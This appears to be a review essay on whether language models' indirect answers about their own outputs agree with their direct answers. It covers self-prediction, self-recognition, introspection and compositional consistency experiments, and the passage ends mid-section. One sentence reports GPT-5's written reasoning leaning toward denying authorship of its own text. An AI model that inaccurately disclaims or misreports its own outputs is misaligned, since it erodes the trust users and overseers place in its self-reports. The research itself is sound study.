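# Do language models answer indirect questions about their own outputs consistently with their direct answers?

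## What it means to ask a model about its own output

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and predicts how it continues. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models, and people use them by typing a prompt, which can be a question, an instruction or an unfinished sentence. A prompt can also be about the model itself. Someone who has asked "What is the best movie of 2022?" can open a new conversation and ask, "What would your response be to 'What is the best movie of 2022?'" The first question is direct, and the model's reply to it serves as the ground truth. The second is indirect, because it asks the model what its output to another prompt is or would be. The two replies often name different movies, though one would expect them to match. Researchers care about the mismatch partly because they would like to learn about models by asking them, and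 an indirect question is one of the few requests for a self-report whose answer anyone can check.

### How a model produces an answer

Models work on tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" 44%, "the" 33% and "your" 15%. The program running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

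One run of the network, from the tokens that go in to the probabilities that come out, is a forward pass. The computation moves through a stack of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers (activations) into new lists for the layer above. At the top the network produces one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a formula converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

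p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a number that the user can set. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with logits 2 and 1. At T = 1 they get 73% and 27%. At T = 0.5 the gap widens to 88% and 12%, and at T = 2 it narrows to 62% and 38%. As T approaches zero the top token takes nearly everything, and drawing at random from the distribution becomes the same as greedy decoding, the rule of always taking the most probable token. Greedy decoding is convenient for experiments on self-report because it gives a model one definite answer to each prompt, against which a forecast is right or wrong.

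The context window is the text that a model can use while it generates. Experimenters put the direct and the indirect question in separate contexts so that the model cannot copy one answer from the other. What the model retains from training is stored in its weights, which stay fixed during a conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on additional data, for instance to make it follow instructions or to teach it to forecast its own answers.

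Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Each token it writes is added to the context, so a model that has written "2 × 3 is 6" can use the 6 when it then adds 4. A model that must answer immediately has to do all its reasoning within the forward passes that produce the answer.

### The formal requirement

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, use symbols to express the expectation that a model's direct and indirect answers agree. Let p be a prompt and g(p) the model's greedy output for it. Let p' be a template, a prompt with exactly one blank, and let f(p', p) be that template with p written in the blank. If p is "2 × 3" and p' is "What would your response to '_' be?", then f(p', p) is "What would your response to '2 × 3' be?" The sign ~ means that two strings are semantically equivalent,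 that is, one can replace the other without changing the meaning, allowing for small changes in grammar.

Some templates, on this account, leave the meaning of whatever fills the blank untouched, so that f(p', p) ~ p for every p. Chen and colleagues call the filled-in versions hypothetical transformations. *Language model self-knowledge*, an undated set of working notes with much the same notation, has the phrase "identity prompt transformations". That name brings out the assumption better, since the template is meant to behave like multiplication by one. The requirement is then

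g(f(p', p)) ~ g(p)

and a model that meets it for all prompts and all such templates is hypothetically consistent. The requirement follows from a broader one, that equivalent prompts should get equivalent outputs. An identity transformation of p is equivalent to p by definition, so its output has to match. The proof takes one line, and all the weight rests on the definition. Nobody expects a model to pass on every prompt, so Chen and colleagues measured the share of cases in which models agreed with themselves, and reported poor rates for several GPT-3 and GPT-4 models.

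Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reject the identity template, "What would your output be given P?", as a test because a model could answer it by ignoring everything before P and responding to P. They instead ask for a property of the output, such as its second character or whether it is an even number. If g(P) is the model's output and h extracts the property, the correct reply is h(g(P)). For example, if the prompt is "Near the summits of Mount" and the model's continuation is "Fuji", the correct reply to a question about the second character is "u". A model that ignores the question and only continues the prompt replies "Fuji", which is wrong.

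A feature of an output contains less information than the full output, so it can be easier to guess. If a model's number completions are even 80% of the time, it can score 80% by always forecasting "even". Binder and colleagues therefore compare forecasts with the score from always guessing the most common answer. Sampling at a higher temperature also complicates the target, because the output varies more. If a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, its forecast of the second letter is well calibrated if it is "a" 70% of the time.

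Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) give a definition that covers all of this in *Me, Myself, and π*. They treat the model as a policy π, a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far, and ask whether the model can accurately compute some chosen function of that policy without writing out any reasoning. The property h(g(p)) is the special case in which the function computes a feature of the greedy output.

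### Consistency and correctness

Suppose a model outputs 8 when the prompt is "2 × 3". The table compares the replies that fit this output with those that fit the true product.

| Prompt | Reply that fits the 8 | Reply that follows from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| "What would your response to '2 × 3' be?" | 8 | 6 |
| "Would your response to '2 × 3' be greater than 7?" | yes | no |
| "Would your response to '2 × 3' be even?" | yes | yes |
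| "2 × 3 + 4" | 12 | 10 |

A model that replies 6 to the indirect question gets the product right, which it failed to do on the direct question, but it wrongly predicts its own direct answer. The question about evenness does not distinguish calculating the product from predicting the direct answer. This is a reason to choose features that differ between the likely answers.

The sum in the last row illustrates compositional consistency, which is agreement between a model's answer to a whole problem and its answer after its own result for one part is substituted into the problem. Here the substituted problem is "8 + 4". A model that outputs 12 for both the whole problem and "8 + 4" has carried its error through, so it is consistent in the ordinary sense. The definition in Chen and colleagues classes it as inconsistent because the definition also requires a correct answer to the part. If the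 model recovers from its error and outputs 10 for the whole problem but 12 for "8 + 4", the definition counts the case as neither consistent nor inconsistent. Their compositional measure therefore depends partly on correctness, unlike their hypothetical measure.

### Why multi-step reasoning raised the question

Chen and colleagues became interested in indirect questions because of problems with several steps. To answer "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?", a model has to settle on a movie, though the question doesn't ask it to name one. If it answers *Everything Everywhere All at Once* when asked directly for the best movie of 2022, it should give that movie's runtime, 2 hours and 19 minutes. They argue that a model whose indirect answers match its direct ones must have "some stored knowledge or computational path" for determining its response to a prompt it has not received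 in that form. The argument applies to models that answer immediately, because with chain of thought the title would already be in the context.

Indirect questions may not test the same ability as multi-step problems. A network might compute the title in one layer and use it to retrieve a runtime in a later one, yet still be unable to produce the title in reply to "What would your response be?" The working notes describe a similar problem, that the field has no straightforward way "to disentangle the internal calculation from the ability to verbalize" its result, and they assume that prompts measure the calculation well enough. If that assumption fails, a low rate of hypothetical consistency is weak evidence about multi-step reasoning. Compositional tests measure such reasoning more directly because they check whether a model uses an intermediate result and don't require the model to report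 it.

### Whether the two prompts mean the same

The formal set-up stipulates that an identity transformation means the same as the original prompt, which is false if taken literally. The correct answer to "2 × 3" is 6 whoever gives it, but the correct answer to "What would your response to '2 × 3' be?" depends on the model, and for a model that outputs 8 it is 8. The formalism also treats a calculation and its result as equivalent, and lets equivalent strings replace each other inside any template. This causes trouble inside quotation marks, because a model's response to the bare prompt "6" may be nothing like its response to "2 × 3".

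A forecast of the model's output g(p) is accurate when it matches g(p), so an accurate and complete answer to the indirect question will agree with the direct output even when that output is wrong. If a model outputs 8 for an arithmetic problem but forecasts 6, it has made a false prediction about itself. This isn't a contradiction, because the forecast is a claim about the model's output rather than about arithmetic.

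Some mismatches between a model's direct and indirect answers are not errors. Binder and colleagues give "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" as an example of a fact that a model might know about itself. Suppose such a model outputs 236,554 for 347 × 682, when the true product is 236,654. If asked what its response would be, it could reply that it would probably give a wrong number near 237,000. That is true and fairly informative, but a strict scorer would mark it as inconsistent because it is not equivalent to 236,554.

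A model can also forecast what it would answer under conditions different from those of its direct answer. Naphade and colleagues asked models to predict, with no written reasoning, which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. In this case the forecast and the immediate answer ought to differ, and the forecast should be compared with the reasoned choice.

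Philosophers have argued over the human version of this problem for decades. Gertler (2011), *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, starts from Gareth Evans's remark that someone asked whether they think there will be a third world war considers the same outward facts as if asked whether there will be one. Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle (2011), *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, treats this as an inference from "p" to "I believe that p". Anyone who infers something from p believes p, so the conclusion is true even when p is false. Gertler objects that the procedure may create the belief it reports. A person with no view on whether it is raining can look out of the window, form a view and report it, but this does not show what they believed when asked. Byrne replies that he never proposed investigating afresh to discover an earlier belief, and that people often just recall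 the fact.

Gertler's objection is stronger than Byrne's defence when applied to a language model. The model gives its direct answer in one context and its report in another, so it lacks the guarantee that comes from inferring the report from its own premise. Frozen weights and greedy decoding make a match more likely, but the extra words in the indirect question are part of the input and can change the output.

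### What a failure or a success can mean

A model that outputs 8 for "2 × 3" may fail to report 8 when asked indirectly for any of three reasons. The network may never have computed its answer to "2 × 3" while processing the indirect question. It may have computed the answer in some layer, but the later steps that compose the reply could not access it. Or the answer may have reached those steps but not been stated, for example because fine-tuning had made the model inclined to say that it cannot predict itself. Only the third case is strictly a failure of verbalisation.

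In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't reflect. They had the open model OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, added a large artificial vector to its activations at one of them, and asked which sentence they had altered. They took the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest logit in a single forward pass as the model's answer. They also trained a linear probe, a simple external classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. For the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

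So a model's reports can be at chance level even when a probe can easily recover the information. It remains unclear whether the model could not access the information or just did not put it into words, and Rubin and colleagues caution that a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Information can also be present before any training, since the probe reached 37.2% on a model with random weights.

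Success is at least as hard to interpret as failure. The simplest way for a model to succeed is re-answering, in which it answers the indirect question as if it were the direct one, without representing itself as the one who answers. Re-answering is Evans's procedure without the final step to "I believe". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) distinguish such procedures from introspection in the strong sense, which they say requires second-order computation, meaning internal states that represent something about the system's other states.

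Binder and colleagues suggest that models answer property questions by self-simulation, in which the network internally computes "Fuji", extracts the "u", and writes only that letter. Singh and colleagues point out that this requires nothing second-order, because the letter comes from the word itself, not from a representation of the model producing the word. Property questions can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary problem-solving. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" has the form of a property report, but nearly any competent model would get it right about itself or any other model. A property question can therefore test self-knowledge only where different models would give different direct answers.

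A model may also recite a stored fact. If its training included many corrections of its multiplication, it may have learned "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" the same way it learned the capital of France. Or it may rely on general knowledge of how models behave, which an outsider has as well. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given their own measured history predicted their behaviour with an average correlation of 0.19, whereas an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same history.

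Such comparisons look for privileged access, meaning information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer with the same inputs, outputs and effort cannot. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual test, which trains the target model and a second model on identical data about the target. If the target then predicts its own behavior better than the second model does, facts learned from that data cannot fully explain the difference.

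Researchers disagree about whether self-simulation counts as privileged access. Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, wants a definition that excludes models that merely simulate themselves and observe the result, since a second model could run the same simulations. Singh and colleagues count internal self-simulation because an observer who has only the prompt cannot recover the simulated response. They disagree because Li allows the observer to query the target model, which Singh and colleagues do not. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes the advantage to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. In his view, this advantage does not show that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes anything.

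## Can a model pick out its own continuation?

To measure hypothetical consistency, Chen and colleagues gave language models a multiple-choice test in which one option was the model's own output. They ran the test between August 2022 and June 2023, so the models are old. Four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, listed here in order of size: ada-001, babbage-001, curie-001 and davinci-003. An appendix adds davinci-001 and GPT-4.

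### The test

The direct questions were unfinished texts. Chen and colleagues took 400 passages from Wikipedia, each with two full sentences and a third cut off at a random point. They took another 400 prompts from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, using only the first speaker's line. Every model continued every prompt by greedy decoding, with no worked examples. The first one to six words of each continuation then became an option in the test.

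In the example that Chen and colleagues give, the passage describes a quilt begun in 1856 that carries the autographs of celebrities and politicians, and it breaks off after the word "Other". With three words to identify, the options are these:

| Option | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A | famous quilts include | babbage-001 |
| B | figures represented on | the Wikipedia article |
| C | notable quilt authors | ada-001 |
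| D | signatures include abolitionists | curie-001 |
| E | notable figures whose | davinci-003 |

The correct reply is E for davinci-003 and D for curie-001, which gets the same list. The indirect question put the passage and the list into one of four templates. One starts "I predict that the next 3 words after", quotes the passage and ends with "would be" and the options. Another has "my next 3 words would be", and a third asks for the words that "I would say". Between one and ten worked examples came before the question, and they always marked the tested model's own continuation as the right answer. Only a bare letter, in upper or lower case, counted as a reply. A model that guessed would score 20%.

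| Model | Wikipedia | DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|
| ada-001, babbage-001, curie-001 | about 20% | about 20% |
| davinci-001 | about 20% | better than the three smaller models |
| davinci-003 | 26–31% | 30–37% |
| GPT-4 | 17.9–27.4% | up to 59.9% |

The ranges cover the different numbers of words. GPT-4 scored 59.9% when given six words. As with davinci-003, the alternatives came from the three small models and the real text.

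Lucky guesses make up most of a score just above 20%. If a model recognises its own continuation in a fraction k of cases and guesses evenly among the five options in the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/5. A score of 31% corresponds to a k of about 14%, 37% to 21%, and GPT-4's best score to 50%. On Wikipedia, GPT-4's best score corresponds to a k of only 9%, and its worst score is slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

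Chen and colleagues could not explain why GPT-4 did so much better on dialogue. OpenAI had trained both GPT-4 and davinci-003 on human ratings of their answers, so that kind of training does not explain the gap between them. One possible explanation, which Chen and colleagues did not test, is that GPT-4 answers the opening line of a conversation in the recognisable style of a chat assistant, whereas an encyclopedia sentence leaves little room for style. Six words would also show more of that style than one word would.

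### What the controls rule out

A model that saw a Wikipedia article in training might remember how its sentences continue. Chen and colleagues therefore used only articles created on or after June 30, 2021, because the GPT-3 models' newest training data was from June 2021, according to OpenAI's documentation. They had no such safeguard for DailyDialog, which is older. But remembering a line from DailyDialog would tend to lower a model's score, because the original line is a wrong option and the right one is the model's own continuation.

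They also dropped every prompt for which two of the five options were the same, which makes the right answer unique and means that davinci-003 cannot have scored by recalling the original text. The filter probably also makes the test harder. When only one word is at stake, models often produce the same one, and those prompts are dropped. The remaining prompts are probably less predictable, with several words almost equally likely, so a small change in wording can change which one a model produces.

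The options in the quilt example are in mixed order. If the model's own continuation had always been option E, the ten worked examples would all have ended in "E" and revealed the answer.

Finally, Chen and colleagues measured how much the options differed in spelling. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. They divided it by the length of the longer string, so "cat" and "cart" are 25% apart. On Wikipedia, the continuations by davinci-003 were on average 65% to 73% away from those of the smaller models and 70% away from the real text. On DailyDialog, the averages ranged from 74% to 79%. They conclude that davinci-003's continuations were not unusually close to or far from any one source. The figures support this, but they only compare davinci-003 with the other four options and don't compare those four with each other. If the three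 smaller models wrote much like one another, davinci-003's continuations could still have stood out. Edit distance also doesn't measure whether a phrase is fluent.

All five options had the same number of words, which is a strength of the design because the model could not use length to identify its own continuation either. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024), Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, could usually tell its own texts from those of other AI models when lengths varied. Once they equalised the lengths, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones, but its ability to tell them from other models' texts disappeared or became much weaker.

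### Choosing the best text instead of one's own

The controls don't rule out that davinci-003 and GPT-4 simply picked the best-written option. Each was by far the strongest model in its own line-up, so that option would often have been its own text.

Later work makes this explanation hard to dismiss. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write questions whose answers might reveal which model wrote them, then asked each model to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's in about 88% of cases, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's in about 30%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The models largely agreed on whose answers to pick, and their ranking resembled public leaderboards, except for GPT-4. The overall pattern stayed the same when Davidson and colleagues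 asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, repeated this comparison with newer models. They showed each model two texts and asked either which one it had written or which was better. Models that recognized their own text more often also tended to prefer it more often, and one rate statistically accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of text. Models recognized their own text almost perfectly when the other text came from a weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one.

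St. Amand and colleagues controlled for text quality by estimating how well each model would do against a rival that human voters rated equally. In the two-text test, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above chance, 17 of them by a statistically significant margin. This suggests that some recent models probably do recognise something of their own in a text, beyond its quality. The experiment on GPT-3 and GPT-4 had no equally rated rivals, so it is unclear how much of the 59.9% reflects recognition and how much reflects a preference for better text.

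A preference for good writing would raise the scores of strong models and lower those of weak ones, because a weak model's own continuation is rarely the best option. If ada-001 had the same preferences as davinci-003, it should have scored below 20%. It scored about 20%, which looks more like picking letters at random.

A version of "choose the most fluent option" would also have worked for every model. Because the continuations came from greedy decoding, a model's own continuation is almost guaranteed to be the option to which it assigns the highest probability after the bare passage. An experimenter who compared the five options by those probabilities would find the right one nearly every time, for ada-001 as much as for GPT-4. A model could get the same result without any self-knowledge by re-answering, which here means continuing the passage internally and choosing the option that matches.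 Most of the models stayed near 20%, so they evidently did not manage even this.

Like good taste, worked examples can help a model pick its own continuation without recognizing it as its own. A model that sees ten lists with the right option marked can learn what the marked options have in common, such as a more polished style, and look for it in the eleventh list. St. Amand and colleagues left worked examples out of their tests for this reason. Chen and colleagues report rates averaged across tests with different numbers of examples, so their results don't show how much the examples helped.

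The test could hardly have worked without examples, though, because the wording of the templates is ambiguous. "I predict that the next 3 words after" a passage "would be" can be read as a question about how the article really continues. A model that understood the sentence in this ordinary way would choose the option from Wikipedia and be marked wrong. This ambiguity lowers the score, and the examples partly correct for it.

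### The trouble with letters

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an option and then write the letter that belongs to it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) call matching letters to options "symbol binding", and they found that many models of that time were bad at it. In one of their examples, GPT-3 answered "A" when option A was pizza, and answered "A" again when they put French beans first.

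Robinson and colleagues measured this ability by asking 100 four-option science questions, each in all 24 possible option orders. They counted how often a model gave its most frequent answer to a question, judged by content rather than letter, whether or not it was correct. A model that always replies "A" gets 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. The instruction-tuned Davinci model did very well, while the instruction-tuned Curie model was close to 25%. That Curie model is probably the curie-001 used in the self-recognition test, or a closely related model.

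If curie-001 could not reliably match a letter to an answer in elementary science, its 20% on the quilt and similar passages is almost no evidence of whether it could recognise its own words. The smaller ada-001 and babbage-001 are unlikely to have matched letters to answers any better. Worked examples improved symbol binding in the tests by Robinson and colleagues, so the examples may have helped here too, for that reason and not because they helped the models recognise their own text.

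Newer models handle letters far better, but they still seem to choose an option first and then find its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes on the activations of two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, as the models answered four-option questions. The model's choice of option could be decoded right after the last option, but the letter could be decoded only later, near the point where the model writes its answer. When the researchers reassigned the letters without reordering the options, the early signal followed the content and the late signal followed the new letter.

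A model could therefore choose its own continuation but print the wrong letter, which would lower its score. The rule that only a bare letter counts also lowers scores, because a model that wrote out "notable figures whose" would get no credit despite identifying its own words correctly. So for a model that truly recognises its text, the published rate is a lower bound on how often it does so. It is not a lower bound on self-knowledge in general, because good judgement of text quality and worked examples can raise the score of a model that doesn't recognise its own text.

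### Recognition and prediction

The formal requirement is about prediction, but the test measures recognition, since the model only has to pick out its output from the options given. A model that can predict its continuation can also pick it out, provided it can handle the format, but a model may recognise its continuation without being able to predict it. Recognition should therefore be easier, and offering options should raise the score.

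Even so, recognition depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, a text and a list of all ten names, and asked which model had written it. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, and random guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts, and six of the ten models never named themselves. This task differs from choosing among continuations because the model must know its own name and have some idea of how a model with that name writes. Reluctance to claim a text may also affect the answers. In one case, GPT-5's written reasoning leaned towards denying authorship on the grounds that it would be wrong to claim a text without being certain.

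Models can also react to their own text without being asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read answers written by themselves and by the others. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many tokens. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own text. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, did not show it. G. and Lindsey also found that models can say whether someone else has inserted words into their reply, but that they do this through a different internal mechanism from the one behind the change in entropy. A model that scores low when asked to identify its own text, whether it answers in words or by letter, may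 therefore still respond differently to that text internally. The GPT-3 experiment collected only letters, so it could not have detected this.

Researchers have since tested later models by free prediction, as in the experiments by Naphade and colleagues. The model must write down a word of its upcoming answer, with no options to choose from.

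## Do answers to sub-questions agree with the answer to the whole?

In a compositional test, an experimenter gives a model a whole problem, asks it one part separately, and checks whether the answers fit together. The model doesn't have to answer a question about itself, as it does when it picks out or predicts its own words. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class agreement between the answers as instance-level because neither answer refers to the other. They contrast it with meta-level consistency, which is agreement between a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour.

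### One sum, asked in pieces

Chen and colleagues explain their test with the sum (2 × 3) + (6/2). The model gets "2 × 3", "6/2" and the whole expression as separate prompts. Suppose it replies 6, 3 and 9. The experimenter then substitutes the model's result for each part into the whole, one at a time, which gives two new prompts, "6 + (6/2)" and "(2 × 3) + 3". If the model replies 9 to both, its answer to the whole agrees with its answers to the parts.

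Suppose the model again answers 6 and 3 for the parts but 12 for the whole, perhaps because it added the second 6 without halving it. The prompt "6 + (6/2)" has one fewer operation because 6 replaces "2 × 3", and the model answers 9. It has given 12 and 9 for the same sum, although it answered "2 × 3" correctly.

For the arithmetic experiment, Chen and colleagues randomly generated 400 expressions of this kind, using whole numbers from 1 to 999, the four basic operations and up to five levels of nesting. They asked the models from the multiple-choice test, including GPT-4, to evaluate every sub-expression, with three to ten worked examples before each question. Every model was consistent in less than 50% of cases. GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than davinci-003, and both were more consistent than the other models.

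The other experiment used GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, each with a translation into a query language called FunQL. The question "Which state has the city with the most population?" becomes state(loc_1(largest_one(population_1(city(all))))). The models translated 400 such questions, as well as phrases from them, such as "city with the most population". Substitution would have mixed English and code, so Chen and colleagues instead checked whether the model's translation of the phrase was correct and reappeared in its translation of the whole question. The best models passed less than 65% of the time, though every model improved with more worked examples.

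Chen and colleagues call the GeoQuery rate an upper bound, since finding the fragment inside the whole is a looser condition than getting the same final answer. However, the check is strict about notation and can count two ways of writing the same thing as an inconsistency. In one of their examples, a model translates "Texas" as stateid('texas') but writes state(name("texas")) when it translates "how many people live in Texas?", although both fragments evidently refer to the same state.

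### Accuracy inside the measure

The published measure also requires the model to answer the part correctly, so its labels can differ from labels based on agreement alone. The table shows the measure's labels for the part "2 × 3".

| Reply to "2 × 3" | Reply to the whole | Reply after substitution | Final answers agree? | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 9 | yes | consistent |
| 6 | 12 | 12 | yes | consistent |
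| 6 | 12 | 9 | no | inconsistent |
| 8 | 11 | 11 | yes | inconsistent |
| 8 | 9 | 11 | no | not counted |

The condition covers only the part, so a model that gets the whole sum wrong in the same way twice still counts as consistent.

This seems to matter more in GeoQuery than in arithmetic. In arithmetic, 90% of the inconsistencies were of the kind in the third row, where the part was right and the final answers differed. In the other 10%, the model carried an error through. Counting those as agreement would raise a consistency rate of 50% to at most 55%, so the low arithmetic scores mostly reflect real disagreement. In GeoQuery, about 59% of the inconsistencies arose because the translation of the part was missing from the whole, and about 41% because the part was wrong. If the wrong fragment did reappear in the whole in those cases, as the definition requires, counting them as agreement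 would raise a rate of 65% to as much as 79%. The breakdowns of inconsistencies pool the models, so these estimates are rough.

Chen and colleagues also plotted each model's accuracy on arithmetic against its consistency and found a nearly straight line. They conclude that training models to be correct seems to help make them consistent. But much of the line follows from the definitions, because a model that is always right is always consistent, and one that gets a part wrong cannot be. Suppose a model gets the part right 90% of the time, the whole 50% and the substituted version 60%. If its errors are independent and no two wrong answers coincide, it would be consistent 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 27%, of the time, even with no tendency to agree with itself. With accuracies of 95%, 80% and 85%, it would be consistent 65% of the time. The line therefore doesn't show that accurate models keep better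 track of their own answers. A model that makes the same mistake twice would be better evidence of that, since two wrong answers rarely match by chance.

### Too little computation

There is a serious objection to drawing strong conclusions from these results, because Chen and colleagues made the models answer immediately. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes every token through the same fixed number of layers. A long calculation may need more consecutive steps than the layers provide, in which case the model should write out its steps. Substitution removes a step, so a network with just enough layers for the shorter problem would get the part and the substituted version right but fail on the whole. This would produce the kind of inconsistency that made up 90% of the arithmetic total. The failure would come from too little computation and would be weak evidence about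 whether the model can identify its own answers.

Theory supports the objection, within limits. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic with brackets, using remainders modulo a prime so that every number fits in one token. They proved that if a network has a fixed number of layers and its width grows no faster than a given polynomial in the input length, then at some length it cannot evaluate every expression without writing out the steps. The proof assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as most complexity theorists believe. This means roughly that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can. But a network with five layers and a constant width can solve expressions of any given length if it writes out the steps, because the effective depth grows with the text.

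The theorem applies only to expressions that are long enough, so it doesn't show that five levels of nesting are too many for GPT-4. Only experiments can show what particular models can do. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school maths problems when trained to write out its steps, and 5.2% when trained to answer directly. Newer models can do more without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time without it on questions that take people about three minutes, a limit that has doubled roughly every year. But some tasks need more steps in sequence as they get larger, and eventually exceed any fixed depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that open reasoning models dropped to the baseline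 on one such problem when they lost the content of their written chain.

The same pattern appears in factual questions that require hardly any calculation. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that must answer immediately often fail a question that combines two facts, even though they can state each fact separately.

Chen and colleagues reply that a model sometimes has to respond directly, and may then give contradictory answers to equivalent prompts. That is a good reason to measure the inconsistency, since someone who receives 12 one day and 9 the next is badly served whatever the cause. But it doesn't answer the objection about self-knowledge. Separating the two explanations requires models that still contradict themselves when they are allowed to write out their reasoning.

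### Contradictions with the reasoning written out

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models whether one book or film was released before another, which of two historical figures was born first, and where one US city lies relative to another. They asked about every pair in a set, usually of 20 items, in both orders, and told the models to analyse each question step by step before answering.

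Each reply about dates is drawn as an arrow from the item the model puts earlier to the one it puts later. If the model never contradicts itself, the items can be put in an order where every arrow points forward. If it puts A before B, B before C and C before A, no such order exists. The inconsistency score is the number of arrows that point backward in a good order, divided by the number of pairs, which is 190 for 20 items. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so the score is an upper bound. A model that always replied "before" would contradict itself on every pair and score 100%. GPT-4o scored 4.2% on books and films, which is eight backward arrows.

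| Model | Books and films | Older historical figures | Recent figures | Family tree | Contradictions spotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 15.0% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 68.6% | 9.5% |

The three date columns measure only whether a model's answers contradict each other, without checking them against the true dates. In the family-tree task, the models got ten facts about eleven people and had to infer the other relationships. Those facts determine the right answers, and the score is the error rate, so this measure depends on accuracy, as the earlier one did. Some of the errors were still contradictions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 made one person both the great-grandfather of Z and the grandmother of X.

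For the last column, Lin and colleagues gave the models sets of map directions that could not all be true and invited them to point this out. GPT-4o rarely contradicted itself about dates, yet it noticed only 15% of the contradictions in the directions. o4-mini noticed nearly all of them but contradicted itself more often than GPT-4o on all three sets of dates. The ability to notice contradictions in a given text evidently doesn't keep a model's own answers consistent across separate conversations, where it cannot see its other answers.

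Lin and colleagues found several causes in the transcripts. Models recalled different dates for the same event on different occasions, or favoured "before" over "after". Some analysed the two items in reverse order but did not switch the relation back at the end. Others made mistakes with negative longitudes. These causes don't look like a shortage of computation.

Teaching the models the facts didn't make them more consistent. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the locations of US states, and its accuracy rose by 69 points to 96%, but its inconsistency on comparisons between states stayed at 33%. A second small model, Qwen2 7B, became more accurate but also more inconsistent on every set. The starting scores implied by this comparison don't match those in the main results, so the direction of change is more trustworthy than its size. Still, the results are evidence against the idea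 that training for correctness also improves consistency, at least when models are trained on the parts and tested on the relations between them.

Pres and colleagues give a general explanation for such disagreement: ordinary training scores each answer on its own and never compares the answers to two related prompts. Perfect answers would agree anyway, but when a model errs, ordinary training doesn't push its errors to agree. They propose adding a reward for agreement to the usual objective. The usual objective is still needed because a model rewarded only for agreement could, for example, give every question the same answer.

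### Agreement without the correctness condition

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, also compared answers to parts and wholes, but did not require the answer to the part to be correct. Their test uses two-step questions. A model answers the whole question, then the first step, then the second step with its answer to the first filled in. The score depends only on whether its answers to the second step and the whole question agree. They ran the test on twelve models without written reasoning, from 4 to 671 billion parameters, using four collections of 403 to 625 questions each.

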